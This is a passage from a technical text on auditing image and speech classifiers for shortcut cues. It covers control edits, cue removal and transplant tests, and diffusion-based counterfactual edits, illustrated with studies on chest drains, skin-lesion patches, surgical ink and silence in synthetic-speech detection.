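A simpler answer to missingness bias is to measure it and subtract it. For each X-ray, the auditor makes a control edit by covering an equally large area that doesn't contain the drain, using the same fill. The net effect is the change from removal minus the change from the control edit:

$$\text{net}_i=\left[f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\text{removed}})\right]-\left[f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\text{control}})\right]$$

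Suppose the average predicted probability of pneumothorax is 0.90 on the original X-rays, 0.60 with the drain covered and 0.82 with control patches. Covering the drain lowers the probability by 0.30 and the control patches lower it by 0.08, so the net effect is 0.22. If the 100 individual net effects have a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval is 0.18 to 0.26. The auditor should calculate the interval from the individual net effects because an X-ray with a large drop from one patch probably has a large drop from the other.

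The original score $f(x_i)$ cancels out of the formula, leaving $f(x_i^{\text{control}})-f(x_i^{\text{removed}})$. The net effect therefore compares two edited X-rays and includes any effect of differences between the two patches. A control patch that lies over the same lung as the drain and covers similar structures is better than one in the black corner above the shoulder. To learn how much the covered anatomy matters, the auditor can also put the drain's mask in the same position on X-rays of undrained patients with a pneumothorax. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly uses random masking as a reference, to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of an unfamiliar picture.

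*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the class even when the pixels are gone. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) measures this effect by comparing object-shaped masks with broken-up ones whose shape carries little information. A long thin gap where a drain used to be still looks a lot like a drain, so a plain rectangle may be better for both edits, even though it covers more of the lung.

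Control edits don't rule out one serious rival explanation, which is that the drain lies across the edge of the collapsed lung, so covering it also hides the real sign of the disease. To test this, the auditor can give the same edited X-rays to a comparison model trained on data in which drains were equally common in both classes. Suppose this model's probability falls by 0.10 when she covers the drain and by 0.07 with the control patches, a net effect of 0.03. Subtracting this from the audited model's net effect of 0.22 leaves 0.19. If the comparison model's net effect were 0.20 instead, the edit would probably have damaged evidence that both models need.

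The two models should have the same architecture and similar scores on the original X-rays. Otherwise they may differ in their sensitivity to blank patches, as the ResNet and the transformer did, or in how far their scores can fall. The two models in the horse study differed in both design and training data.

### Tennis rackets and people

Plumb and colleagues built a removal test called SPIRE to find objects that a model uses to recognise other objects. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, on COCO, which includes outlines of the objects in each photograph. For each pair of objects, they took photographs containing both, covered one with a grey box that didn't hide the other, and counted how often the model changed its answer about the uncovered object.

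Covering the people changed the model's answer about tennis rackets in 63% of the photographs. Of roughly 2,700 pairs with enough photographs, 29 had answers that changed at least 40% of the time. The average over all pairs was 10.0% and the median was 7.7%, which Plumb and colleagues take as evidence that grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain the 29. If the box itself accounts for 10 percentage points, hiding the people accounts for about 53 in the racket photographs.

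The true figure may be lower, because a tennis player takes up more of a photograph than many COCO objects do, so the box is bigger than average. Jain and colleagues removed people from 21,634 COCO photographs and found that a ResNet's predictions about other objects changed more than those of a transformer with deleted tokens.

Plumb and colleagues' unedited photographs suggest the same thing. The model detected rackets in 86.6% of the photographs with people and 41.2% of those without. If nearly all the answers that changed in the removal test were lost detections, the model detected rackets in only about 24% of the edited photographs, well below 41.2%. The comparison is rough, since a racket photographed on its own may be easier to recognise. Placing person-sized grey boxes elsewhere in the same tennis photographs would have shown how much the boxes contributed.

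A second experiment is more convincing because it includes comparison models. For 13 pairs of objects, Plumb and colleagues trained models on sets of 2,000 photographs that varied in how strongly the two objects were associated. In eight pairs, accuracy on a balanced test fell as the association became stronger in either direction, and covering the cue generally changed more answers. The architecture and the edits were the same throughout, so they can't explain the trend. In the other five pairs, accuracy barely fell even when one object almost guaranteed the other.

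Conversely, a model can seem to rely on a cue that is no more common with the class than in the whole dataset. The 29 pairs include toothbrushes and people, although people appear in 54% of the photographs with toothbrushes and in 54% of all photographs. An auditor looking at a table of cue against class would have had no reason to suspect this pair. The model may have learned the link less directly, but somebody brushing their teeth is often close to the camera, so the grey box may have hidden most of the picture.

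The list also includes ties and cats, which appear together less often than chance would predict. Here a cat would count as evidence against a tie, so covering the cat should make the model more likely to report a tie. SPIRE counts changed answers in both directions together, so an auditor would need to count each direction separately to check this.

### Silence in recordings of fake speech

Trimming a recording is like cropping a picture. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) tested detectors of synthetic speech trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and fake recordings. They had noticed that genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end, probably because speech synthesisers usually add none.

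They measured performance by the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fake recordings as often as it rejects genuine ones, and guessing gives 50%. A small network that received only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1%, so the cue-label association was strong. The researchers then trimmed the silences at both ends and tested an LSTM, a network that processes a recording step by step:

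| Training recordings | Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 7.35% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 35.32% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 27.28% |

The 35.32% is evidence about the original detector, because only the test recordings changed. The 27.28% comes from a different detector, trained without the silences, so it shows how well an LSTM can do with the remaining information, not what the original detector used. The same goes for RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, whose equal error rate rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when Müller and colleagues trained it on trimmed recordings. That rise shows the silences contained useful information. The ordinary RawNet2 probably used it, but retraining can't prove that it did.

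The jump from 7.35% to 35.32% is too large to dismiss, but the length of the silence may not explain all of it. Müller and colleagues note that silences also contain faint background noise that a synthesiser may not imitate well, which would be a legitimate sign of a fake. Trimming removes this noise too. It also makes recordings start abruptly, and no control edit tested the effect of that. An auditor could instead cut every opening silence to the same short length, which would remove the difference in length but keep some of the noise. She should also compare each recording's score before and after the cut. If the detector treats long silences as a sign of genuine speech, genuine recordings should lose most of their "genuine" score, while fakes that already had little silence should barely change.

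### Covering the lungs instead of the cue

An auditor with no particular cue in mind can reverse the removal test by covering the part of the image a doctor would need and checking whether the model still gives correct answers. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the public collection PadChest and five conditions, including pneumonia and pneumothorax. They made four masked versions of the X-rays by removing either the lungs or everything else, using either the lungs' outlines or rectangles. They trained networks on the full X-rays and on each masked version, then tested them on all five versions.

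Networks trained and tested on X-rays with rectangles over the lungs still did well. Their lowest AUROC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the uncovered part of the images contained more information than those three facts. As with retraining on trimmed speech, this shows only that the information was available.

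The relevant networks for an audit are those trained on full X-rays. For all five conditions, they did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. Missingness bias may explain some of the poorer performance on lungs-only X-rays, because a pair of lungs on a black background looks less like a normal X-ray. Sourget and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of edited and full X-rays using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.90 for X-rays without lungs and 0.76 for those with only the lungs.

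It can't so easily explain why the networks did well without the lungs. Some legitimate evidence remains, because an enlarged heart is still visible between the masked lungs and fluid around the lungs may lie outside the mask. But when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks, the scores for most conditions didn't drop sharply until the masks covered most of the picture.

They also showed 75 X-rays, some full and some masked, to a radiology resident with five years' experience. On the X-rays with the lungs masked out, the resident identified 2 of the 35 conditions that were present. This supports the idea that the networks used something doctors don't, although the test had only one reader, who also found the full X-rays difficult without knowing the view.

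Sourget and colleagues expected networks trained on X-rays without the lungs to do badly on data from elsewhere, and the networks' AUROCs on ChestX-ray14 were only 0.51 to 0.63. But the researchers tested them on full X-rays, which were not in their training data. The low scores therefore mix the effect of a new dataset with the effect of including the lungs.

The eye photographs gave a different result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and in particular from the size of the hollow in its centre relative to the disc. Sourget and colleagues used 1,345 photographs from a collection called Chákṣu. These are the AUROCs when training and test pictures had the same mask:

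| Visible part of the picture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance, as they should. But the network that saw only the disc may have been using its size, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Sourget and colleagues tested this by enlarging the masks for only one class. Even the smallest enlargement raised that network's AUROC to 1.0. The mask's outline now separated the classes perfectly, so the contents of the disc no longer mattered. An auditor who covers everything outside the correct region can miss a shortcut within it.

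### When removal changes nothing

Suppose the auditor covers the drain and the score doesn't change. If the confidence interval is wide, she needs more X-rays. If it is narrow, the model didn't need the drain on those X-rays, but it may still use drains on others. The drain can be redundant when another cue or the disease itself is enough to produce the same answer.

Consider an invented model that starts with log-odds of −2 and adds 6 for a visible lung edge and 6 for a drain.

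| Covered | Log-odds | Probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | More than 0.999 |
| Drain | 4 | 0.98 |
| Lung edge | 4 | 0.98 |
| Drain and lung edge | −2 | 0.12 |

Covering the drain lowers the probability by less than 0.02 and changes no decision at any ordinary threshold. The log-odds fall by 6, so the auditor would notice the effect if she recorded them. But if a model responded only to the strongest sign present, and two signs were equally strong, its log-odds would not change until she covered both, so this check would also miss the effect.

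Sourget and colleagues' heatmaps for enlarged hearts highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart itself, which hints that the two are redundant cues. Heatmaps are weak evidence, as the watermark experiments showed, but a network could plausibly use both. If it can recognise an enlarged heart directly, covering the pacemaker may hardly affect its answer in an obvious case but still change it in a borderline one.

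To test for a backup cue, the auditor covers the drain alone, the second tube alone, and both together, and makes control edits of matching size. If the score drops only when both are covered, the model can use either cue when the other is missing. The number of versions doubles with each added cue, so five cues require 32 versions of each X-ray, including the original but not the controls.

If the model can fall back on the disease itself when the drain is covered, she can return to the patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, especially those the model wrongly flags. If covering the drain removes these false alarms and covering control patches does not, the model relies on drains in those patients, even if covering the drain changed nothing in patients with a pneumothorax.

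## Transplanting the cue onto other classes

A transplant test adds the cue to pictures from classes that it doesn't normally accompany. An auditor can copy a real chest drain from another patient's X-ray, whereas removing a drain requires her to invent the part of the lung behind it. If the model treats drains as a sign of pneumothorax, adding one to an X-ray of healthy lungs should raise the pneumothorax score, much as adding the copyright tag to a picture of a sports car led the model to label it "horse".

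### How to transplant a cue

The auditor cuts out a few dozen real examples of the cue, because a single drain might be unusual. She takes them from pictures outside the training set, so the model can't be recognising a fragment it memorised. She then puts each one where such cues normally appear, at its normal size.

Plumb and colleagues pair their removal procedure with one for adding objects, which finds an object's outline in one photograph and copies the pixels inside it to the same place in another. The object's position and size are realistic for the original photograph but may not suit the new one, so a person might float in mid-air or cover the tennis racket. Someone needs to look through the results and discard the bad ones.

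X-rays need a different technique because the brightness of overlapping structures roughly adds up. If the auditor pasted a drain as an opaque strip, she would also paste pieces of the first patient's ribs. A better method is to estimate how much the drain brightened the original X-ray and add that brightness to the new one.

For each picture $x_i$, she then computes

$$t_i=f_c(x_i^{\text{added}})-f_c(x_i)$$

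where $f_c$ is the score for the class associated with the cue. A positive value means that the cue moved the picture towards that class. She averages the differences and calculates an interval as in the removal test.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, ran this test on a skin cancer classifier. They used dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin) from the public ISIC archive. Of 19,298 benign lesions, 8,973 had an elliptical coloured patch beside them, used to calibrate colours. None of the 2,506 malignant lesions had one, so in this dataset a patch always meant a benign lesion.

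The researchers adapted VGG16, a standard network, to these images. They then cut patches out of benign images and inserted them into the malignant images of the test set. They discarded by hand the images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. They counted the network's answer as "malignant" if it gave malignancy a probability of at least 0.4.

They also trained a second network of the same design after replacing every patch in the training images with artificial skin. These are the results for both:

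| Malignant images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without a patch | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Sensitivity with an added patch | 0.191 | 0.512 |
| Images whose probability of malignancy fell | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Images whose diagnosis changed | 69.5% | 33.5% |

The 69.5% must be a share of all 361 images, because sensitivity also fell by 69.5 points. Nauta and colleagues describe it as a share of the cancers that the original network had diagnosed correctly, but the loss among those was 0.695 / 0.886, or 78%.

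The retrained network's results are harder to explain, because it had no patches to learn from, yet adding one still changed a third of its diagnoses. Nauta and colleagues checked whether the patches were hiding something important. When they filled the same areas with artificial skin instead, the large falls in probability did not occur, so the patches themselves must have caused them. The researchers suggest that patches were so unlike anything in the retrained network's training data that its answers became unreliable.

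If so, part of the original network's result may also be a reaction to a strange object, although real patches were familiar to it and only the pasting was new. Going by the published figures, the average probability of malignancy fell by about 0.46 in the original network and 0.20 in the retrained one. Subtracting the retrained network's entire drop probably overcorrects, but it still leaves more than half of the original effect.

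The retrained network is also an imperfect comparison, because the artificial skin appeared only in benign training images and the network could have learned to treat traces of inpainting as a sign of a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues found no strong bias of this kind, but when they inpainted random areas of images without patches, sensitivity fell from 0.868 to 0.793 in the retrained network and only from 0.902 to 0.870 in the original. Some of the inpainted areas covered part of a lesion, but that was true for both networks.

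A better comparison model, like the one suggested for drains, would train on images in which patches are equally common in both classes, so that its training includes patches but they don't help predict the diagnosis.

### Controls for a pasted object

Pasting a cue into a picture can change the output even if the model hasn't learned to associate the cue with the class. The model may react to an unfamiliar object, or the object may cover something useful or clash with its surroundings, for example because it has a hard edge or the wrong lighting. The controls below use the same pictures as the main test, except the one that adds the cue to pictures of its own class.

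| Control | Expected if the model has learned the association | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Paste an unrelated object of the same size and brightness in the same place | Little movement towards the associated class | It moves the output as much as the cue does |
| Paste the cue in an implausible position | No more movement than in the usual position | It has a larger effect there |
| Add the cue to pictures of its own class that lack it | The score for that class rises, or stays near its maximum | The score falls |
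| Record the score for a class with no link to the cue | No rise | It rises as much as the score for the associated class |

A network that detects drains anywhere in an X-ray may respond to one across the neck as strongly as to one in the chest, so an equal effect in the implausible position doesn't count against reliance. A much smaller effect there is some evidence of reliance, because a general reaction to strange objects wouldn't obviously depend on the drain being in the right place.

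Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, used an unrelated object in their own test of a skin lesion classifier. Heatmaps and images sorted into groups had led them to suspect the black frames that some dermatoscopes leave around a picture, and the rulers that doctors hold beside a lesion. They added each to images of benign and malignant lesions. For comparison, they also added a red circle, which doesn't occur naturally in such collections. The numbers are average changes in the prediction, in percentage points:

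| Added object | Malignant lesions | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 2.21 | 1.23 |
| Red circle | 2.27 | 1.50 |
| Black frame | 30.77 | 32.04 |

The ruler moved the predictions no more than the red circle, an irrelevant object, did, so these averages give no reason to think that the network had learned anything about rulers. Without the red circle for comparison, the ruler might have looked like a weak shortcut. The frame had a far larger effect. The network called 31 of 884 benign lesions malignant before the researchers added frames and 228 afterwards.

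A small red circle is a poor control for a frame, though, because the frame changes many more pixels and runs around the whole picture. A grey or blue frame of the same width would show whether the network responds to black frames like those in its training data or to any thick border.

The auditor can also run the test on models that could not have learned the association. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 18 networks on randomly shuffled melanoma labels and gave them edited images. Statistically significant responses appeared in these networks too, so significance alone is weak evidence that a model relies on a shortcut.

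An auditor who compares transplant effects between models should first divide each model's responses by the standard deviation of its scores. The largest response from the researchers' first shuffled network was only about 2% of the typical value for the real melanoma classifiers, but the network's scores hardly varied from image to image. When the researchers made this correction for each network, the figure rose to 47%.

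### Which way the answers move

The direction of change is often more informative than its size. If a pasted patch merely hides useful parts of the picture, the model has less evidence, so it should rate malignant lesions as less malignant and benign lesions as less benign. If the model has learned that patches mean "benign", its predictions for both kinds of lesion should shift towards "benign".

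Let $a$ be the average change in the log-odds of the associated class on pictures from the other class, and $b$ the average change on pictures from the associated class that had no cue. Then

$$\text{pull}=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad \text{loss}=\frac{a-b}{2}$$

The pull is the movement that both classes share, and the loss is the movement of each class away from its own label. The split is exact only if lost evidence affects both classes equally, so it is a rough guide. With invented numbers for the skin classifier:

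| Added object | $a$, malignant lesions | $b$, benign lesions | Pull towards "benign" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | +3.0 | +2.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated sticker | +0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The sticker mostly makes the model less certain, while the patch shifts all predictions towards "benign". Nauta and colleagues reported transplants only onto malignant images, where both effects lower the predicted probability of malignancy. Adding patches to benign lesions without them would have been a useful test. The original network correctly classified just 53.7% of those lesions, so accuracy had plenty of room to rise.

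*From What to How* (2025) gives a real example with both classes, although the cue was a reddish tint rather than an object. The researchers had found that a melanoma classifier built on the image model WhyLesion-CLIP seemed to use red or pink backgrounds. When they manipulated the red colouring, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas but rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. Both classes therefore moved towards "non-melanoma", by 20.6 and 14.7 points, whereas damage to the images would be expected to lower both accuracies. That is an average pull of about 18 points and an average loss of accuracy of about 3. These figures don't show whether the colour that mattered was in the background or the lesion.

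Predictions can also shift in the same direction across classes because the model reacts to unusual images in general. In the experiments on covered regions, blank patches made one network more likely to predict "crossword puzzle" and made another classify brain scans as healthy. The black frames clearly shifted predictions towards "malignant", by almost the same amount for benign and malignant lesions. But without a test using frames of another colour, we can't tell whether the model was reacting to black frames in particular or to the images looking unusual.

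A learned association is easier to test for with more classes. Suppose an auditor pastes the copyright tag onto images of cars, boats and cats. If the tag hides useful detail, the model might mistake the cars for buses and the cats for dogs. If the model is reacting to the tag's strangeness, its predictions for all three might shift towards the same class, but there is no particular reason for that class to be "horse", and an unrelated logo should have a similar effect. If the tag raises the score for "horse" on all three but not the scores for other wrong classes, and the logo doesn't have this effect, a learned association is by far the most natural explanation. With only two classes, a general reaction to strangeness could easily produce the predicted result by chance.

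The prediction of a transplant's effect has to come from the training data, because the association in the test pictures may be different. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) took a model that accepts both pictures and text and trained it further on pictures of simple shapes, in which one feature was strongly associated with the absence of a label. In the test pictures, the same feature was associated with the label's presence. A method that used only correlations in the test pictures got the direction of the feature's effect right 18% of the time, while the researchers' method, which uses the model's internal numbers, got it right 92% of the time. An auditor who predicted the direction of a transplant's effect from such test pictures could reject a shortcut that the model uses.

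### Marking real skin

If the auditor can add the cue to the real object and photograph it again, pasting is unnecessary. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this with gentian violet, the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin. They tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

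They photographed 130 lesions, 107 of them benign moles and 23 melanomas, without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked photographs down to the lesion to remove the ink. Winkler and colleagues report these results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% (79–99.2) | 84.1% (76.0–89.8) | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% (85.7–100) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2) | 0.922 |
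| Cropped | 100% (85.7–100) | 97.2% (92.1–99.0) | 0.993 |

Specificity is the share of benign moles that the network correctly calls benign. The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107 benign moles. The rise in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is in the expected direction. The AUROC fell by less than 0.05 because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, which largely preserved their ranking.

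This is about as close as anyone can get to the missing photograph. The lesion and the patient are the same, and the ink was on the skin when the camera took the picture, so it has the right lighting and blur and no pasted edge. The two photographs may still differ slightly in angle, focus or lens pressure. These differences should push scores in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain 41 extra false alarms, and an auditor could measure their effect by photographing each unmarked lesion twice.

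Removing a cue can be more misleading than adding it, as the cropped images show. If cropping had only removed the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, but it reached 97%. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. An auditor who had only the marked and cropped images would have attributed a 51-point loss of specificity to the ink, but adding ink to the unmarked lesions lowered specificity by only 38 points. Cropping the unmarked photographs as well would have measured the effect of cropping on its own.

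Winkler and colleagues' experiment shows that the network relied on ink when classifying those lesions, because almost nothing else changed. It doesn't show how that reliance arose. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training data. The network might instead respond to any dark mark near a mole, which could be tested with ink of another colour.

An auditor can do the same if she has access to suitable subjects, adding the cue is harmless, and she can take the picture in the usual way. Pen marks, rulers and calibration patches meet these conditions. A chest drain doesn't, because inserting one would harm a healthy volunteer, and even a second X-ray means more radiation. She could lay a drain across a dummy chest used to check X-ray machines, but the model may not respond to a dummy as it does to a person. The original subjects of an old public collection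 are usually out of reach, so she would need new ones, and the result would describe the model's behaviour on those.

Existing photographs are sometimes a useful check on a pasted result. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a collection with 75 real pictures for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each picture shows a suspected cue for the class but not the object that the class is named after. The paper includes examples that four ImageNet models still assign to that class. Pasted edges can't explain these errors, but something else in the picture could be contributing along with the cue, as in any comparison of unedited pictures.

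### How often the cue decides ordinary cases

A successful transplant doesn't show how often the cue changes the model's answer on the pictures where it normally occurs. In the ISIC archive, no malignant lesion had a patch, so the 69.5% applies to a combination that never occurs in the test set.

Nauta and colleagues also ran the removal test, which is closer to the ordinary case, by replacing the patches on benign lesions with artificial skin. The original network's probability of malignancy rose for 99.7% of these images, by 0.268 on average, but only 21.1% of the diagnoses changed, compared with 0.6% in the retrained network. The original network's diagnosis therefore depended on the patch for about one in five of the benign lesions that had one. Since 46% of benign lesions had a patch, this is about a tenth of all benign lesions.

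These figures also allow a rough split of the gap between real images with and without a cue into reliance on the cue and other differences between the images, which the stratified comparison could not separate. The original network's specificity was 0.999 on benign lesions with a patch and 0.537 on those without, a gap of 46 points. Removing the patches lowered the 0.999 to 0.788, so reliance accounts for about 21 points. The remaining 25 points are the difference between the inpainted lesions and those that never had a patch. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to accompany more clearly benign lesions. The retrained network had a similar gap even though removing patches hardly affected it, which supports their explanation unless traces of inpainting were helping the network.

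The transplant result matters in clinics where some malignant lesions are photographed with a patch. If pasted patches have the same effect as real ones, the expected fall in sensitivity is 69.5 points multiplied by the share of malignant lesions with a patch. At a clinic where that share is 10%, sensitivity would fall from 88.6% to about 82%. If patches appeared on malignant lesions as often as they do on benign ones in the archive, it would fall to about 57%.

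## Editing the cue with generative models

Covering a drain with a grey box or pasting a patch beside a mole leaves traces that the model being tested may react to. A generative model, which learns from a large collection of pictures or texts to produce new ones like them, can leave fewer traces. It can replace a drain with realistic lung, and it can change cues that can't be cut out, such as a smile or the wording of a sentence. But it may also alter things besides the cue, which are called off-target changes.

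An auditor can use a generator in two ways. A cue edit tests a hypothesis she already has. She names the cue, the generator changes it, and the audited model only scores the result. A model-guided edit can suggest a hypothesis. A program uses the audited model to search for a small change that flips the model's answer, and the auditor then looks at what changed.

### How a diffusion model changes a picture

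Most recent methods for editing images use diffusion models. Training starts with a real picture $x_0$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the noise level $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and the picture disappears into the noise. A network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

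To edit an existing picture, the program adds only a moderate amount of noise, which destroys fine detail but leaves the layout. It then removes the noise step by step and steers each step towards the desired change. The steering can come from a text prompt. The network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

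A larger $w$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

A classifier can also steer the edit. The program works out how each pixel would have to change to raise the classifier's score for, say, "no pacemaker", and shifts the picture that way. Using a pacemaker detector produces a cue edit, while using the heart disease model under audit produces a model-guided edit.

### Adding and removing pacemakers

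Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, steered their edits with a cue detector separate from the audited model. A detector needs a clean picture to guide the edits well, but the picture is noisy until the last step. An older method therefore generated a complete clean picture at every step. Weng and colleagues instead solved the noise equation for $x_0$, which immediately gives a slightly blurred estimate of the clean picture. This cut the time for 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

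To keep the edits small, the program penalized differences from the original picture. In the second half of the process, it also restored everything except the areas that had changed most.

To find out whether such edits can measure reliance, they trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the cue. In the 50% set, the cue gave no information about the label. They then took a balanced set of test pictures, removed the cue where it was present and added it where it was absent. These are the changes in the predicted probability of disease:

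| Disease and cue | Positive training cases with the cue | Average size of change | Fall after removing the cue | Rise after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

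The average change also grew with the association for rulers beside skin lesions, and for smiles in a task that involved judging people's age. For a given cue, every network received the same edited pictures, so damage from the editing probably doesn't explain the trend.

The network trained on balanced pacemaker data is a comparison model. Its predictions changed by 0.12 on average, but the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, so the average signed change was close to zero. An auditor who recorded only the size of the changes could mistake this variation for reliance on pacemakers.

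Although every positive case in the most biased training set had a drain, removing drains lowered the predicted probability of pneumothorax by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. The network may have used other evidence when a drain was removed. The edits may also have left much of each drain visible. On the collection with drains, the edits changed the cue detector's confidence by an average of only 0.22, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers.

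### Protecting the rest of the X-ray

A generator can also remove too much. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used an existing method called LANCE to remove a pneumothorax from an X-ray, and the chest drain disappeared too. LANCE edits the whole image according to a prompt, and the diffusion model had learned from its training X-rays to associate the two.

RadEdit edits images with a diffusion model and two masks. The edit mask marks the only area the prompt can affect. The keep mask marks what must stay the same, and the program restores that area from the original after every diffusion step. The model can still adjust the area outside both masks without the prompt, which prevents a visible seam around the edit.

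The researchers used the masks to edit the pneumothorax out of X-rays that also showed a drain, leaving the drain in place. This is the opposite of a removal test, which removes the cue and keeps the disease. X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax are scarce. They made up only 1% of CANDID-PTX, the collection the researchers used, and the test set had just 16. The editing produced more than 600.

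In a second experiment, all the COVID-19 cases came from one collection of X-rays and all the other cases from another. Pérez-García and colleagues removed the signs of COVID-19 from the positive X-rays but left everything else, including the letters that mark left and right. For each task, they compared a model trained on the biased data with one they expected to be more robust.

| Task | Model | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
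|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| | Trained on other data, also to outline pneumothoraces and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19 | Positive and negative cases from different collections | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| | All cases from the same collection | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The disease should be gone from every edited X-ray, so accuracy on these images is the share classified as negative. The model trained on CANDID-PTX still classified 82% of them as showing a pneumothorax, compared with 18% for the more robust model. If the edits had left obvious traces of the disease, the more robust model should have classified more of the images as positive. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models were trained on different X-rays and performed different tasks.

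This experiment tests whether the model's predictions depend on the disease, but it doesn't establish that they depend on the drain. Something else in the picture was enough to trigger the biased pneumothorax model. The drain is the obvious candidate, but the edited X-rays also kept any other tubes and signs of serious illness. An auditor could remove the drain from the same edited X-rays and check whether the false alarms disappear. The COVID-19 result leaves even more possible cues, because the edits preserved every difference between the two collections outside the diseased areas.

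The masks came from outlines and boxes that accompanied the X-rays. Pérez-García and colleagues also tried DiffEdit, which chooses the area to edit automatically, on X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain. Its masks matched the hand-drawn outlines poorly, with a Dice score of 18.4 out of 100, and often included the drain.

### Letting the audited model choose the change

A model-guided edit starts with a picture and a target label $y'$ that the model doesn't currently give it. A loss $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from the target. The simplest search repeats this step:

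$$x_{\text{new}}=\Pi\left[x-\alpha\,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x),y')\right)\right]$$

The program uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to change every pixel's value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that decreases the loss, and $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original.

Attackers use the same kind of search to fool image classifiers. With an ordinary classifier, the search often ends with a picture that looks identical to the original but gets a different label, because many tiny changes add up to a large effect on the score. This adversarial noise shows that the model is sensitive to an invisible pattern, but the auditor can't use it to learn whether the model relies on drains or watermarks.

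Diffusion models can filter out much of this noise. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the picture and removes it again before the classifier scores it. This tends to remove fine patterns, so the search has to change something larger, such as a mouth or a background.

However, Qiao and colleagues also penalise changes to features that are associated with the label but don't cause it. They want explanations that make sense to people, and they acknowledge that the model may rely on the features they protect. An auditor should leave out this penalty because it suppresses the edits that would expose a shortcut.

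In a set of face photographs used by Delzer and Bender, every photograph has a watermark, usually bold if the person is smiling and faint if not. A classifier trained to recognise smiles learned to use the watermark. Suppose a search starts with an unsmiling face and aims for the label "smiling". It could change the mouth, or it could leave the mouth alone and make the watermark bolder. If the watermark edit flips the label, the auditor has a good reason to test watermarks, even if she had never thought of them. She would also know to test how bold the watermark is, not whether there is one, since smiling and unsmiling photographs both have one.

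*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for correcting models. A person or a trusted second model compares each edited picture with the original and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture keeps the original's label and goes into the training data. The judge only has to recognise a smile and doesn't need to know about watermarks. In another example, editing photographs of blond women sometimes produced blond men, which revealed that a hair colour classifier was using gender.

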